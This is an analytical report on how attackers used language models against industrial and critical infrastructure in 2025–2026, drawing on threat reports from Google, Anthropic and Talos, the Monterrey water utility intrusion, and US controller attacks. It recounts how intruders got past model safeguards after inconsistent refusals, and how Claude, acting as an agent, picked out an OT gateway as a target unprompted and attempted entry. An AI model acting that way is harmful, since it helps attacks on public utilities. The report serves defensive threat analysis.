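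The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers, like ordinary users, used language models most often for research and troubleshooting. This is the closest the series comes to ranking reconnaissance against other uses, but "research" here includes much besides research on targets. Some attackers had used models to work out the internal hierarchies and outside suppliers of large companies, which Google thought would once have taken considerable manual effort. Google also saw a suspected Chinese group use agents to explore the systems of two Asian companies with little human oversight.

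The two most recent reports are mostly about agents. In September, according to the security news site CyberInsider, Google described an attacker who had used agents to build and launch a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Google also described a Chinese-linked espionage group that had tried to build an agent to observe a target and explore its network, but never finished it. In November, Google announced an attack that its analysts believed AI had run from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The attackers' tools included scripts for reconnaissance inside a victim's network.

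| Google report | Subjects of research, or targets, in its examples |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Armed forces, defence organisations, companies in 11 sectors, OT, South Korean nuclear plants |
| November 2025 | Cryptocurrency wallets, Israeli defence, cloud systems |
| February 2026 | Defence and cybersecurity companies, people in Pakistan, separatist organisations |
| May 2026 | Large companies' staff and suppliers, a Japanese technology firm, an East Asian cybersecurity platform |
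| September 2026 | Cloud systems and login details |
| November 2026 | French media, entertainment and education websites, a US aerospace organisation, organisations in Asia |

Only the examples from January 2025 clearly concern industrial systems. Google chooses examples partly to show what has changed since its previous report, so a group that kept asking a chatbot about power stations would be less likely to be included. The later examples therefore don't show that attackers lost interest in industrial systems. Google also has a commercial reason to stress automation. The announcement of the November report, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes its own AI product for defending against such attacks.

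### Anthropic's 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers selected these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail about what each user had done.

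The researchers summarised the activity on each account and matched the techniques it involved to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The catalogue has 14 broad aims, called tactics, and many specific techniques for achieving them. They recorded 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences (all techniques) | 84.4% |
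| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement, or spreading from one system to others in a network | 6.5% |
| Reconnaissance before a break-in | Not given |
| Discovery inside a network | Not given |

The catalogue treats learning about a target from outside as one tactic, "reconnaissance", and learning about a network from within as another, "discovery". Guru and colleagues say that people used Claude for both, but do not give the share of accounts for either. They report that one discovery technique, finding out which user accounts exist on a system, became 8.9% more frequent between the first and second halves of the year. They also found that network and account discovery were among the activities for which the highest-risk users relied on Claude most heavily.

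The study's other figures barely narrow the range of possible shares for reconnaissance and discovery. Four tactics used mostly in the later stages of an attack, including lateral movement, made up 8.7% of all observations. The remaining 91.3% is a combined figure for ten tactics, including reconnaissance and discovery, so either of those two could be common or rare.

An observation also seems to record whether a user used a technique, rather than how often. Accounts averaged about 16.7 observations, close to the 16 different techniques that the median account used. If each technique counted only once, someone who researched one company would look the same in the data as someone who researched 500.

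Guru and colleagues say little about infrastructure. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries. They used Claude as an agent that explored the victims' systems and decided what to examine next without waiting for instructions. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. Guru and colleagues do not say whether the attackers reached any OT or what kinds of infrastructure these organisations ran, and "critical infrastructure" usually includes banks and telephone companies as well as water and power.

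Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines three assessments:

- Up to 35 points depend on the user's apparent intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, and on other intelligence about them. Claude itself graded technical skill.
- Up to 35 points depend on how far the model could enable the harm the user asked for and on how the user reached it. Tools that let the model take actions score highest.
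- Up to 30 points depend on actual or possible consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and human investigators.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that more people were using Claude for work inside victims' networks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic also released more capable models during the year, and because the score accounts for what the model could contribute, the same request may have scored higher later in the year. The percentages cannot show whether the number of attackers grew, because the accounts are a selected sample.

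The model's grading of technical skill had little effect on how the accounts ranked. When the researchers removed technical skill from the score, the rank correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. But this test covers only one component. Automated classifiers also contributed to the consequences score, and if the summary of an account left out a few questions about a target, the later analysis could not recover them.

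### What attackers' own logs add

Talos used a different kind of evidence. AI coding tools often save a record of the user's conversations on the computer where they run, along with instructions the user has written for the model. Talos collected these files from attackers who had carelessly exposed them. It called the collection significant but did not give its size, and it selected cases to show the range of what it had found.

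The files cover models from several companies, and Talos did not rely on those companies to detect the misuse. The files also record people's mistakes and repeated attempts in more detail than the short examples in Google's reports. Talos sorted the activity into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations and looking for software flaws. None of the cases it describes in detail involves industrial equipment.

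In several cases, reconnaissance was part of a larger operation. One group had built a system of agents that gathered information about victims, broke into their networks and kept access without human help. Talos found that the system had succeeded several times, mainly in Southeast Asia. Another operator had a list of 9,180 target computers around the world, apparently chosen because they were exposed to the internet and might run certain software. Talos found no preference for any industry or country. An attacker like this could reach a utility without researching utilities, so a count of people who ask about infrastructure would miss the attacker.

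Talos's main finding is that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI helps them achieve. One person with little understanding of programming got a model to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but then struggled to fix and improve it. A more experienced bulk-email operator, who was a weak programmer, used AI to build and run a large mailing system. Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded what this person could do, although much of the work was repairing faults the AI had introduced. The most skilled users built sophisticated systems for breaking into networks.

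Anthropic's data seem to conflict with this, but the two studies measured different things. In Anthropic's data, technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Much of that score reflects what a user asked for and what harm might follow, so a novice who made a dangerous request could score high even if they then failed to use the answer. Talos looked at whether the things people built worked well.

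The same distinction applies to the claim in the title of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Talos's cases support the claim that AI lets weaker attackers attempt more and approach more targets, but they do not suggest that it makes them as competent as a state's hackers. Wider reach may be enough for attacks on poorly protected controllers, but not for planned manipulation of an industrial process.

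Talos also found that the models' safeguards gave limited protection. Models refused some requests, including attempts to test companies' systems without proof of permission, but they did so inconsistently, and most users eventually got what they wanted. The model used to build the traffic-flooding tool began to object only after it had supplied a basic working version. Google had been more positive in January 2025, when it reported that Gemini's safeguards had restricted content that would have made attackers more capable.

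Google was assessing its own safeguards, and the two reports are more than a year and a half apart. Talos's sample may also exaggerate how often safeguards fail, because someone who gives up after an early refusal leaves only a short log and no malware. Neither company reported what share of harmful requests the models refused. Estimating that share requires an experiment in which researchers know every request, as in RAND's randomised trial.

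### What the samples miss

All of these collections depend on somebody noticing the attacker, which is hard during reconnaissance because the questions are often ordinary. Google made this point in February 2026 about a North Korean group that had used Gemini to look up defence companies, technical jobs and salaries. A recruiter might ask the same things, but Google considered the questions malicious because it already knew who was asking.

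Google started from groups it already tracked, so it could see their harmless-looking questions as well as their obviously malicious ones, but it missed anyone it wasn't tracking, including most newcomers. Anthropic's sample relies more on what users did. It can include unknown attackers, but it favours people whose misuse was obvious and left plenty of detail. Asking a dozen questions about a water company is probably less obvious and leaves less detail than writing malware, so the way the researchers chose accounts may partly explain the study's 69% for developing capabilities.

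A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Let r be the true share of malicious accounts that only research targets. Let a be the chance that the company catches one of them, and b the chance that it catches any other malicious account. The share of research-only accounts among those caught is then

r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

Suppose that half of all malicious accounts only do research, and that a company catches 2% of those accounts and 40% of the others. Research-only accounts would make up 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, of its sample, when the true figure is 50%. If the company then caught 10% of the research-only accounts, their share would rise to 20% even though the attackers had not changed their behaviour. These rates are invented. Nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, and the companies cannot know them precisely because they don't know how many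 accounts they missed.

The bias could make misuse involving infrastructure look rarer or more common than it is. Investigators may miss ordinary engineering questions, but they may look especially hard at an account that asks about nuclear plants, and a company is more likely to mention such an account in a public report.

A provider also sees only how its own models are used. Google observed little use of Gemini by Russian groups in 2024 and suggested that they might prefer Russian tools, other Western models or models running on their own computers. The Russian malware it described in November 2025 queried a Chinese model. Google's later reports partly fill this gap by including its investigations of break-ins, which can uncover traces of other companies' models. But someone who researches a power company with a model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider.

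### Why frequency does not measure uplift

Even a perfect count of malicious requests would not show how much models help attackers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that attackers' operations have benefited from AI. If every attacker now uses AI, as he assumes, the proportion using it can't rise even if the models become more useful.

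A table of how often each use occurs can also mislead, because rare uses may matter more than common ones. In an invented example, an attacker uses a chatbot 200 times to look up public facts, saving two minutes each time, and once to make sense of a large set of stolen engineering documents, saving 120 hours. The 200 searches save 6 hours and 40 minutes altogether. The work on the documents is about 0.5% of the uses but provides about 95% of the time saved.

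Low figures are just as hard to interpret. Only 54 of Anthropic's 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which is possible only after an attacker has got into a network. Those 54 would be 90% of the users who could have used Claude this way if 60 had got into a network, but 9% if 600 had. Guru and colleagues do not say how many had got in.

Anthropic's risk score comes closer to measuring the model's contribution, but it does not measure uplift either. Up to 35 of its 100 points reflect the attacker's own characteristics, such as skill and clear intent. A capable state group could score highly even if it would have succeeded just as quickly without Claude. Anthropic also had no baseline to compare the scores with.

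One of Talos's cases may not count as an AI-assisted attack, even though AI was present throughout the attacker's servers. The attacker was secretly using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The conversations that Talos recovered were mostly about running and repairing the attacker's own servers, and nothing in them directly connected AI to the creation or spread of the mining software.

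## The Monterrey water utility intrusion

In January 2026 an unidentified intruder broke into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and used Claude to explore the network. Claude found a system connected to the utility's operational technology (OT) and recommended it as a target, although the intruder had not asked about OT. Attempts to get into that system failed. This is the strongest public case of a language model drawing an intruder's attention to industrial equipment, because investigators could examine the attacker's own records instead of relying on what an AI company had seen.

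### The campaign and the recovered records

The utility was one victim of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered it while testing new ways to observe hackers online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit came across publicly accessible evidence of recent attacks, including long conversations between the intruder and Claude. Gambit published a first account in February and a technical report in April.

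The intruder seems to have mainly wanted personal records. Gambit found that they had taken documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records and civil registry files. They had also asked Claude where else they could find government employees' identities, which led Gambit to think that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. A water utility holds staff and customer records, so an intruder like this could have had a reason to break into one without being interested in its pumps.

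Gambit asked Dragos to analyse the part of the campaign that targeted the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May, draws on more than 350 recovered artefacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. It reports that Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote structured reports in Spanish.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) contrasts these records with the evidence for the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Only Anthropic's monitoring had detected that campaign, and the company released no technical traces for others to check, so some independent researchers disputed its account. In the Mexican case, two companies that do not make language models examined material from the attacker's side. They could see the intruder's requests and what the models did in response, whereas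 OpenAI had published only CyberAv3ngers' questions.

The reported victims have confirmed very little. Mexico's electoral institute said that it had found no breach, the state government of Jalisco denied that it was a victim, and the Monterrey utility did not immediately comment. The public accounts also disagree on some details, though none that affect what happened on the utility's network. Gambit counted nine government victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, a summary of its full report, lists 11 plus the utility. Check Point Research describes a single operator, and Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

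Some errors in secondary accounts are more serious. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to late 2024 and attributes it to a named group, whereas Dragos dates it to January 2026 and found no overlap with any group it tracks. Expert Insights also says the intruder consulted Claude as a reference work and got no attack tools from it, which contradicts Dragos's central finding about how the intruder used Claude.

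Both investigators had commercial interests in the case. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos sells OT monitoring, which its article recommends to defenders. It is also an Anthropic customer, according to Bloomberg's *Dragos CEO Says He Won’t Drop Anthropic Without a Formal Order* (2026), and later joined Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme. Dragos therefore had a reason to make the threat to OT look serious and perhaps a reason to avoid criticising Claude, but its account is unflattering to Claude and restrained about what the intruder achieved.

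### What Claude did on the utility's network

Once inside the office network, the intruder told Claude to gather information about it. Claude searched widely and found a server running a platform that links industrial equipment with office systems and lets staff monitor and control that equipment. Claude's output correctly described the platform as a gateway towards operational technology (OT) and rated it as a strategically important target.

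SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* adds detail from Dragos's full report. Claude rated the platform highly because of its relevance to national infrastructure, and recommended prioritizing it. It then consulted the supplier's documents and other public material, and ran two rounds of automated attempts to get in, all of which failed. The intruder moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached any control system or could see any of the utility's industrial operations.

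Dragos stresses that Claude did this "independently", but the word needs some qualification because the intruder had asked for a broad search of the network, which normally includes picking out valuable systems. Anyone who breaks into a water utility can also guess that it controls pumps somewhere, but this intruder might not have noticed alone which server led towards them.

The recommendation was also one of many. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that over the whole campaign the AI produced thousands of detailed reports on which internal targets to attack next. Pointing out a system connected to OT would be strong guidance if Claude had flagged only three of the utility's systems as important, but would mean little if it had flagged 200. A single correct identification also doesn't show how often Claude overlooked industrial systems on other networks or mistook ordinary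 systems for important ones.

The intruder gave a general instruction, Claude singled out the OT platform, and attempts to enter it followed. The model's output therefore very probably changed which system came under attack, though the intruder might have found the platform later by other means. In the CyberAv3ngers case, by contrast, nobody could connect the chatbot's answers to anything the group later did.

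### Research from inside a network

At Monterrey, Claude found the server by exploring a private network, which public-source research could not have replaced. It then used public documents to learn more about the server's software. Judging how much Claude helped requires a different baseline for each step.

| What the intruder needed to know | Where Claude got it | How the intruder might have learned it without a model |
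|---|---|---|
| That the server existed | The utility's internal network | With ordinary network tools, once inside |
| What its software did | General knowledge and public documents | By looking up the name, if they had noticed it |
| That it was worth attacking | Its own assessment | From experience with OT, which this intruder apparently lacked |
| How the water system would respond to a change | No sign that it learned this | Only with far more information from inside |

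Someone without a model could have managed each of the first three items, but connecting them was difficult. Standard tools can list the machines on a network, but the list may be long, and a product name on it means nothing to someone who has never worked with industrial equipment. A search engine would have explained the name, but this intruder was looking for identity records and had no particular reason to search for it.

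A search engine is therefore a poor baseline for this part of the work. CyberAv3ngers already knew what it wanted to find out when it asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment, so OpenAI could reasonably compare the answers with search results. At Monterrey, the model identified what to look into as well as providing the answers. A fairer comparison is with an intruder who has ordinary network tools and has to read through the results without a model's help.

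Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a similar division of labour in other intrusions. Attackers often gave the model a general goal and let it work out the details of a network they did not understand. Anthropic says that people still chose the targets. That was only partly true at Monterrey, where a person chose the utility and Claude proposed a target within it.

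The last row of the table shows where Claude's contribution ended. The platform might have given the intruder a way towards the industrial network, but nothing suggests that Claude had learned anything about how the plant's industrial process worked. The intruder was still in Stage 1, in Assante and Lee's terms.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Anthropic told reporters in February that it had investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It acknowledged that the intruder had eventually bypassed Claude's safeguards, but said that Claude had refused some requests as the campaign went on. Gambit also reported that Claude had warned early in the conversations that the requests looked malicious. These refusals did not prevent the attempts on the OT platform.

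This response addressed the campaign as a whole and came before Dragos published its analysis. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic for comment for its May article, *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, but printed no reply. Anthropic's September report covers the relevant period and presents what the company considers its most notable cases, but its cyber case studies do not include the Mexican campaign.

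OpenAI made two statements that are hard to reconcile. In February it said it had identified the intruder's attempts to break its usage policies, that its models had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. But Gambit said the intruder had turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information, including for advice on moving through networks. In May, OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the intruder had also used GPT-4.1, a model released in 2025, to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. It called this kind of work "inherently dual use" because security teams also do it when they respond to a break-in.

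Both statements could be true if the models refused openly malicious requests but accepted requests to summarise documents. That would be an important gap in the safeguards against reconnaissance, because a request for a summary may contain nothing suspicious. OpenAI did not say whether any of the material that GPT-4.1 summarised came from the water utility.

### Days or weeks reduced to hours

Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for use after a break-in and kept improving it as the intruder reported what worked. Dragos estimates that this compressed "days or weeks" of development into hours. Dragos also says that Claude identified the OT platform within hours of the intruder gaining access to the office network, and that mapping and prioritising a network by hand usually takes "considerably longer".

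Only the second of these is about finding OT, and it has no figure for the manual work. The first has one, but Dragos's wording is loose enough to fit a speedup of either 2 or 60 times. The work went twice as fast if "hours" means eight hours and "days" means two eight-hour working days, and 60 times as fast if "hours" means two hours and "weeks" means three 40-hour weeks.

The software estimate is also hard to interpret because it depends on what the intruder would have done without a model. Dragos says the program's 49 modules drew on publicly available techniques, so the intruder might have used existing tools for much of the work instead of spending weeks writing an equivalent. Those tools would have needed adapting to each network, and Claude's ability to do that quickly was probably a real advantage. But in that case, the model saved only the time needed to adapt the tools, which could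 be much less than the time needed to write 17,000 lines from scratch.

How much Claude helped in finding the OT platform depends on who would have been looking without it. A specialist searching for a route into OT might also have found the platform within hours, in which case Claude saved almost no time. An intruder interested only in personal records might never have noticed it, and a ratio of times can't describe that difference. Dragos compares Claude with a "typical manual operation", which lies somewhere between these two cases. Its analysts have investigated many industrial intrusions, so their estimate of what is typical deserves some weight, though it is not a measurement.

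Nobody can measure how much the models helped, because the intrusion happened once, with the models in use throughout. Gambit found that the intruder compromised several other organisations with manual methods (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), but those intrusions are not a good comparison, because the networks were different and breaking into a network is a different task from exploring it afterwards. A fair test would give people of similar skill copies of the same network, let only some of them use a model, and record who noticed the industrial system and when.

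The intruder also never completed an attack on OT, so there is no duration to compare. Claude helped the intruder get as far as trying to break in, but the attempt failed. Dragos's article says that the models helped develop a "viable" route to OT, which seems too strong for a route that did not work. Jay Deen, the Dragos analyst who wrote it, was more careful when he told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude had begun developing "plausible access paths". He also said the evidence clearly showed that Claude accelerated the broader IT intrusion. That claim is better supported than one about the speed of an attack on OT, because the intruder did steal data from several organisations and the recovered scripts record how the tools changed over time.

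### Whether the barriers have fallen "almost to zero"

Dragos concludes that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS [industrial control systems] or OT-specific capabilities". Others drew more dramatic conclusions from the same case. In WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Rahul Powar, chief executive of the security company Red Sift, says that generative AI is "lowering the barrier to entry almost to zero" and that attackers with little prior expertise can now target critical infrastructure within weeks. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need" specialised knowledge of OT.

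Part of the disagreement is about the word "target". If it means picking out an industrial system and trying to get in, Monterrey supports Powar's claim, because an intruder with no apparent knowledge of OT did both. If it means getting in and causing damage, the case is evidence against the claim, because a barrier stopped the intruder and the model could not get past it.

The intruder was probably not a beginner. They had broken into several government bodies by hand, so they already knew a good deal about attacking office networks, and "little prior expertise" describes only their knowledge of OT. This agrees with Talos's finding that what people achieve with AI depends largely on their existing skill. The case does not show what a complete novice could do with the same models.

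Dragos's publicity goes further than its technical judgement in one place. Dragos states in the summary of its full report that the intruder had no meaningful OT knowledge and that the AI "provided it". Claude provided enough OT knowledge to recognise a platform and explain why it mattered. Ben Am's claim would require much more, including process knowledge.

The summary's point that far more attackers specialise in IT than in OT is more persuasive. Some of those IT-focused attackers already end up on utilities' networks. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a later campaign that affected federal ministries, a transport organisation and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It saw signs that the attackers were using language models to get round technical problems, but it describes data theft and reports no access to OT. The attackers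 also failed repeatedly at routine tasks and left their own server exposed.

If intruders like these learn from models about industrial systems they would otherwise have overlooked, the number of attempts on OT could rise even if no one gets better at attacking it. Suppose that 1,000 intruders get into utilities' office networks, and only 20 know enough about OT to look for it and try to enter. If the other 980 learn about the industrial systems from models and a tenth of them try, the number of attempts rises from 20 to 118. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many data thieves would try. The Monterrey intruder allowed two rounds of attempts and then went back to stealing data, which suggests that such intruders may soon lose interest in OT if their first attempts fail.

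WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) takes roughly this middle position. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, thinks AI is making existing techniques quicker to use, and so increasing the number of people who can attack OT. It does not think AI has introduced new methods yet. That reading fits the evidence better than Powar's, although one intruder cannot establish how much that number has grown.

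Dragos's May 2026 judgement about capabilities concerned models that the intruder had used the previous winter. In November, experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) were still describing a dramatic fall in the barriers to attacking OT, but they were referring to newer and more powerful models. Some of the evidence had also changed by then. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Claude could help develop attack strategies against industrial controllers.

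## The 2026 attacks on US industrial controllers

In the summer of 2026, attackers interfered with industrial controllers at dozens of US water utilities. On 19 August, while the authorities were still investigating, five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write software for use against Siemens controllers. News reports often treated the water utility attacks and the activity described in the warning as one story. They may well be connected, but almost all the evidence of AI use comes from the agencies' warning, which reported no physical effects.

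### The water intrusions

In July, while the United States and Iran were at war, federal agencies said that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting controllers from several manufacturers, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026). Late that month, attackers targeted the operational technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, including Plymouth's, according to state officials cited in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, according to *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted* (Kovacs, 2026). "Targeted" may include failed attempts, so attackers may have gotten into fewer than 100 systems.

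The known effects on the public were limited. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that attackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials issued precautionary boil-water notices. Low pressure can let contaminants into pipes, so utilities often issue these notices before they know whether any have entered.

The effects on equipment may have been more serious. CISA reported that attackers rewrote control and safety logic, weakened alarms and left operators unable to see or control their processes, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). But CISA first issued the advisory with these findings in April, before the July wave, so it is unclear how many of the summer's victims suffered the same interference.

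The Telegraph also reported that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant around the time the US attacks began. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were responsible for both. In late August, the type of plant and the devices the attackers had reached were still not publicly known.

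Commentators differed at first on how firmly to blame Iran. On 18 August, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) called the attacks Iranian and "months in the making". It was an analysis for the think tank CSIS that combined press reports with its experts' judgement. Two days later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the attacks as the suspected work of groups linked to Iran. By December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) was attributing the earlier water attacks to CyberAv3ngers, the group whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had closed in 2024. The case for Iranian responsibility for the campaign as a whole is now fairly strong, but it does not establish who attacked each utility.

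### The advisory of 19 August

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (warning AA26-231A; NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes reconnaissance and preparation against Siemens controllers in the United States. The sectors most affected were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

According to the agencies, the attackers used AI and public information about the controllers to write scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies said this use of AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools. They stated the AI use as fact but were more cautious about the attackers' purpose, which they thought was probably to study facilities in order to disrupt them later.

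The agencies published very little evidence for their claims about AI. They released none of the scripts and did not explain how they knew AI had written them, which model the attackers used or how much of the code people wrote. They gave no figures for the time saved. "Dramatically" could mean that a month's work took a day, or that someone who could never have written the tool now could, which is a different kind of uplift.

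The finding might rest on habits typical of AI-written code, information from an AI company, or the attackers' conversations with a model, which Talos recovered in other cases. Conversations would be the most informative because they could show what the attackers were unable to do themselves, while the style of the code could at best show that a model had written it. The joint finding of five agencies deserves some weight, and an intelligence agency such as the NSA may have good reasons to keep its evidence secret, but outsiders cannot judge from the finding how much the AI helped.

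The agencies named no group or country and did not say whether one group or several were involved. When Greig asked about the advisory, several agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, neither of which had replied by publication. The advisory describes no successful disruption. SecurityWeek observed that it mentions no high-impact attacks, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing.

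| | Water intrusions | Activity in the August advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Water utilities in at least 12 states | Siemens controllers in six sectors, including water |
| Reported effects | Pressure changes and precautionary boil-water notices | None |
| Suspected attackers | Iranian, with CyberAv3ngers named later | Unidentified |
| Evidence of AI use | None established | The agencies' statement, without published evidence |

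There are reasons to suspect a connection. The July alert about Iranian hackers named Siemens among other manufacturers, and the agencies described the activity in the August advisory as part of a wider threat to controllers. Sabin also wrote that the type of device in the advisory had played a key role in the water attacks. But Siemens equipment is very common, so two unconnected groups could easily have chosen it. Even if the same people were responsible for both, they might have used AI-written scripts to prepare at some sites and ordinary software to alter the water pressure at others.

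### What internet-scanning services provided

The attackers in the August advisory used existing internet-scanning services to find exposed controllers. The consultancy summary *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers* (1898 & Co.) notes that they did not scan for targets themselves. Scanning services contact a very large number of internet addresses, record which devices answer and what they appear to be, and let users search the results. Companies also use these services to find equipment they have accidentally left open, and ThreatRoundup recommends that water utilities do so.

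A language model adds little to this part of reconnaissance for someone who already knows how to search such a database, because the service has done the hard part in advance.

A model might still help a newcomer use the service and understand the results. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking groups, argues that AI can shorten the search for vulnerable types of device, according to IntelFusions. The company has not confirmed that CyberAv3ngers used AI for this, and the group did not need a model for its 2023 attacks.

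The August advisory links AI to writing software rather than to reconnaissance. The two overlap somewhat, because some of the scripts read data from the controllers, and the agencies thought the attackers were using this access to understand the sites. A model may therefore have contributed to reconnaissance indirectly, by writing the programs that collected the data. The agencies do not say that a model also interpreted the data, which would have been a more important contribution because it could have given the attackers process knowledge.

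This kind of help should be compared with what the attackers could have done without AI, not with a search engine. They could have written the scripts themselves, paid someone else to write them or adapted existing software. The agencies say that the scripts used freely available code for industrial automation, so other programmers had already solved some of the difficult problems. An experienced programmer might have needed little more than that code and the public documentation, whereas someone who could not program might have been stuck without a model. The advisory doesn't say how well these attackers could program.

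### CyberAv3ngers' 18 months of preparation

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (30 November 2026) is the fullest account of how CyberAv3ngers prepared its recent attacks. Unit 42, which worked on the report with Siemens's product security team, found that the group had targeted exposed control systems at water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain, and had moved from putting slogans on operators' screens to manipulating safety controls.

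According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building up and rotating a collection of rented servers, more than 65 of which Unit 42 identified. It had controlled one of them since January 2024. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) dates the 18 months from February 2025 to August 2026, while ThreatRoundup dates the work from January 2025 to July 2026. Both periods end around the time of the summer intrusions. Unit 42's findings are mostly new information about activity that had already happened by then, although Geller describes them as a new campaign.

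Unit 42 thinks CyberAv3ngers probably connected to exposed controllers with the same commercial software that engineers use, which would have required no custom malware and could have made its activity look like ordinary maintenance. Between March and June 2026, the group equipped one of its machines to work with another family of industrial systems roughly every month. That pace is weak evidence of AI help, because installing commercial software takes much less than a month and nobody outside the group knows how long its members spent learning to use it.

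Once connected, the attackers could copy the project files that contain a plant's control program, change the program, and alter the readings that operators saw. The files are useful for reconnaissance because they contain process knowledge, so an exposed controller could give the group both access to a plant and information about how its engineers had set it up. A model could help someone interpret such files, but Unit 42 is not reported to have found that the group used one for this.

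IntelFusions and ThreatRoundup both summarise Unit 42's findings in detail, and neither mentions any use of AI. IntelFusions had covered signs of AI tools on the same group's infrastructure ten days earlier, so it would probably have reported any AI use that Unit 42 had found. Unit 42 was also looking for AI in other attacks. Six days before the CyberAv3ngers report, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, by Unit 42 researchers Dekel and Fakterman (2026), described intrusions in which AI agents had left distinctive traces.

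This is reasonable evidence that agents did not run CyberAv3ngers' attacks, but weak evidence that its members never consulted a model. Unit 42 studied the group's servers and the traffic they produced, which would not show whether a member had asked a chatbot to explain a piece of engineering software. The group asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment in 2024, and it would be surprising if all its members had since stopped using such tools.

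### Whether AI is "supercharging" attacks on utilities

Sabin's August article appeared on Axios under the headline "AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities", which is stronger than the article's text. Sabin wrote that AI is not fundamentally changing how hackers break into these systems, but is reducing the time and expertise they need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses. Mueller gave the example of attackers who might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals closely before they could attack it successfully.

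That account of how AI could help is plausible and fits the August advisory, but it comes from experts who work for security companies and is not based on measurements. The article also offers no direct evidence that the people who attacked the water utilities learned about the utilities' equipment from a model. It mentions the water attacks and the advisory one after the other, so a reader could easily apply the agencies' finding about AI to the water attacks as well.

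The timing also fits poorly with the headline. The strongest signs that CyberAv3ngers had built AI into its operations came in October. According to IntelFusions, Recorded Future found then that infrastructure the group's operators had probably used contained software for connecting to several AI models. The operators might have installed it earlier, but there is no public evidence that they had it when they attacked the water utilities. They had begun preparing at least 17 months before.

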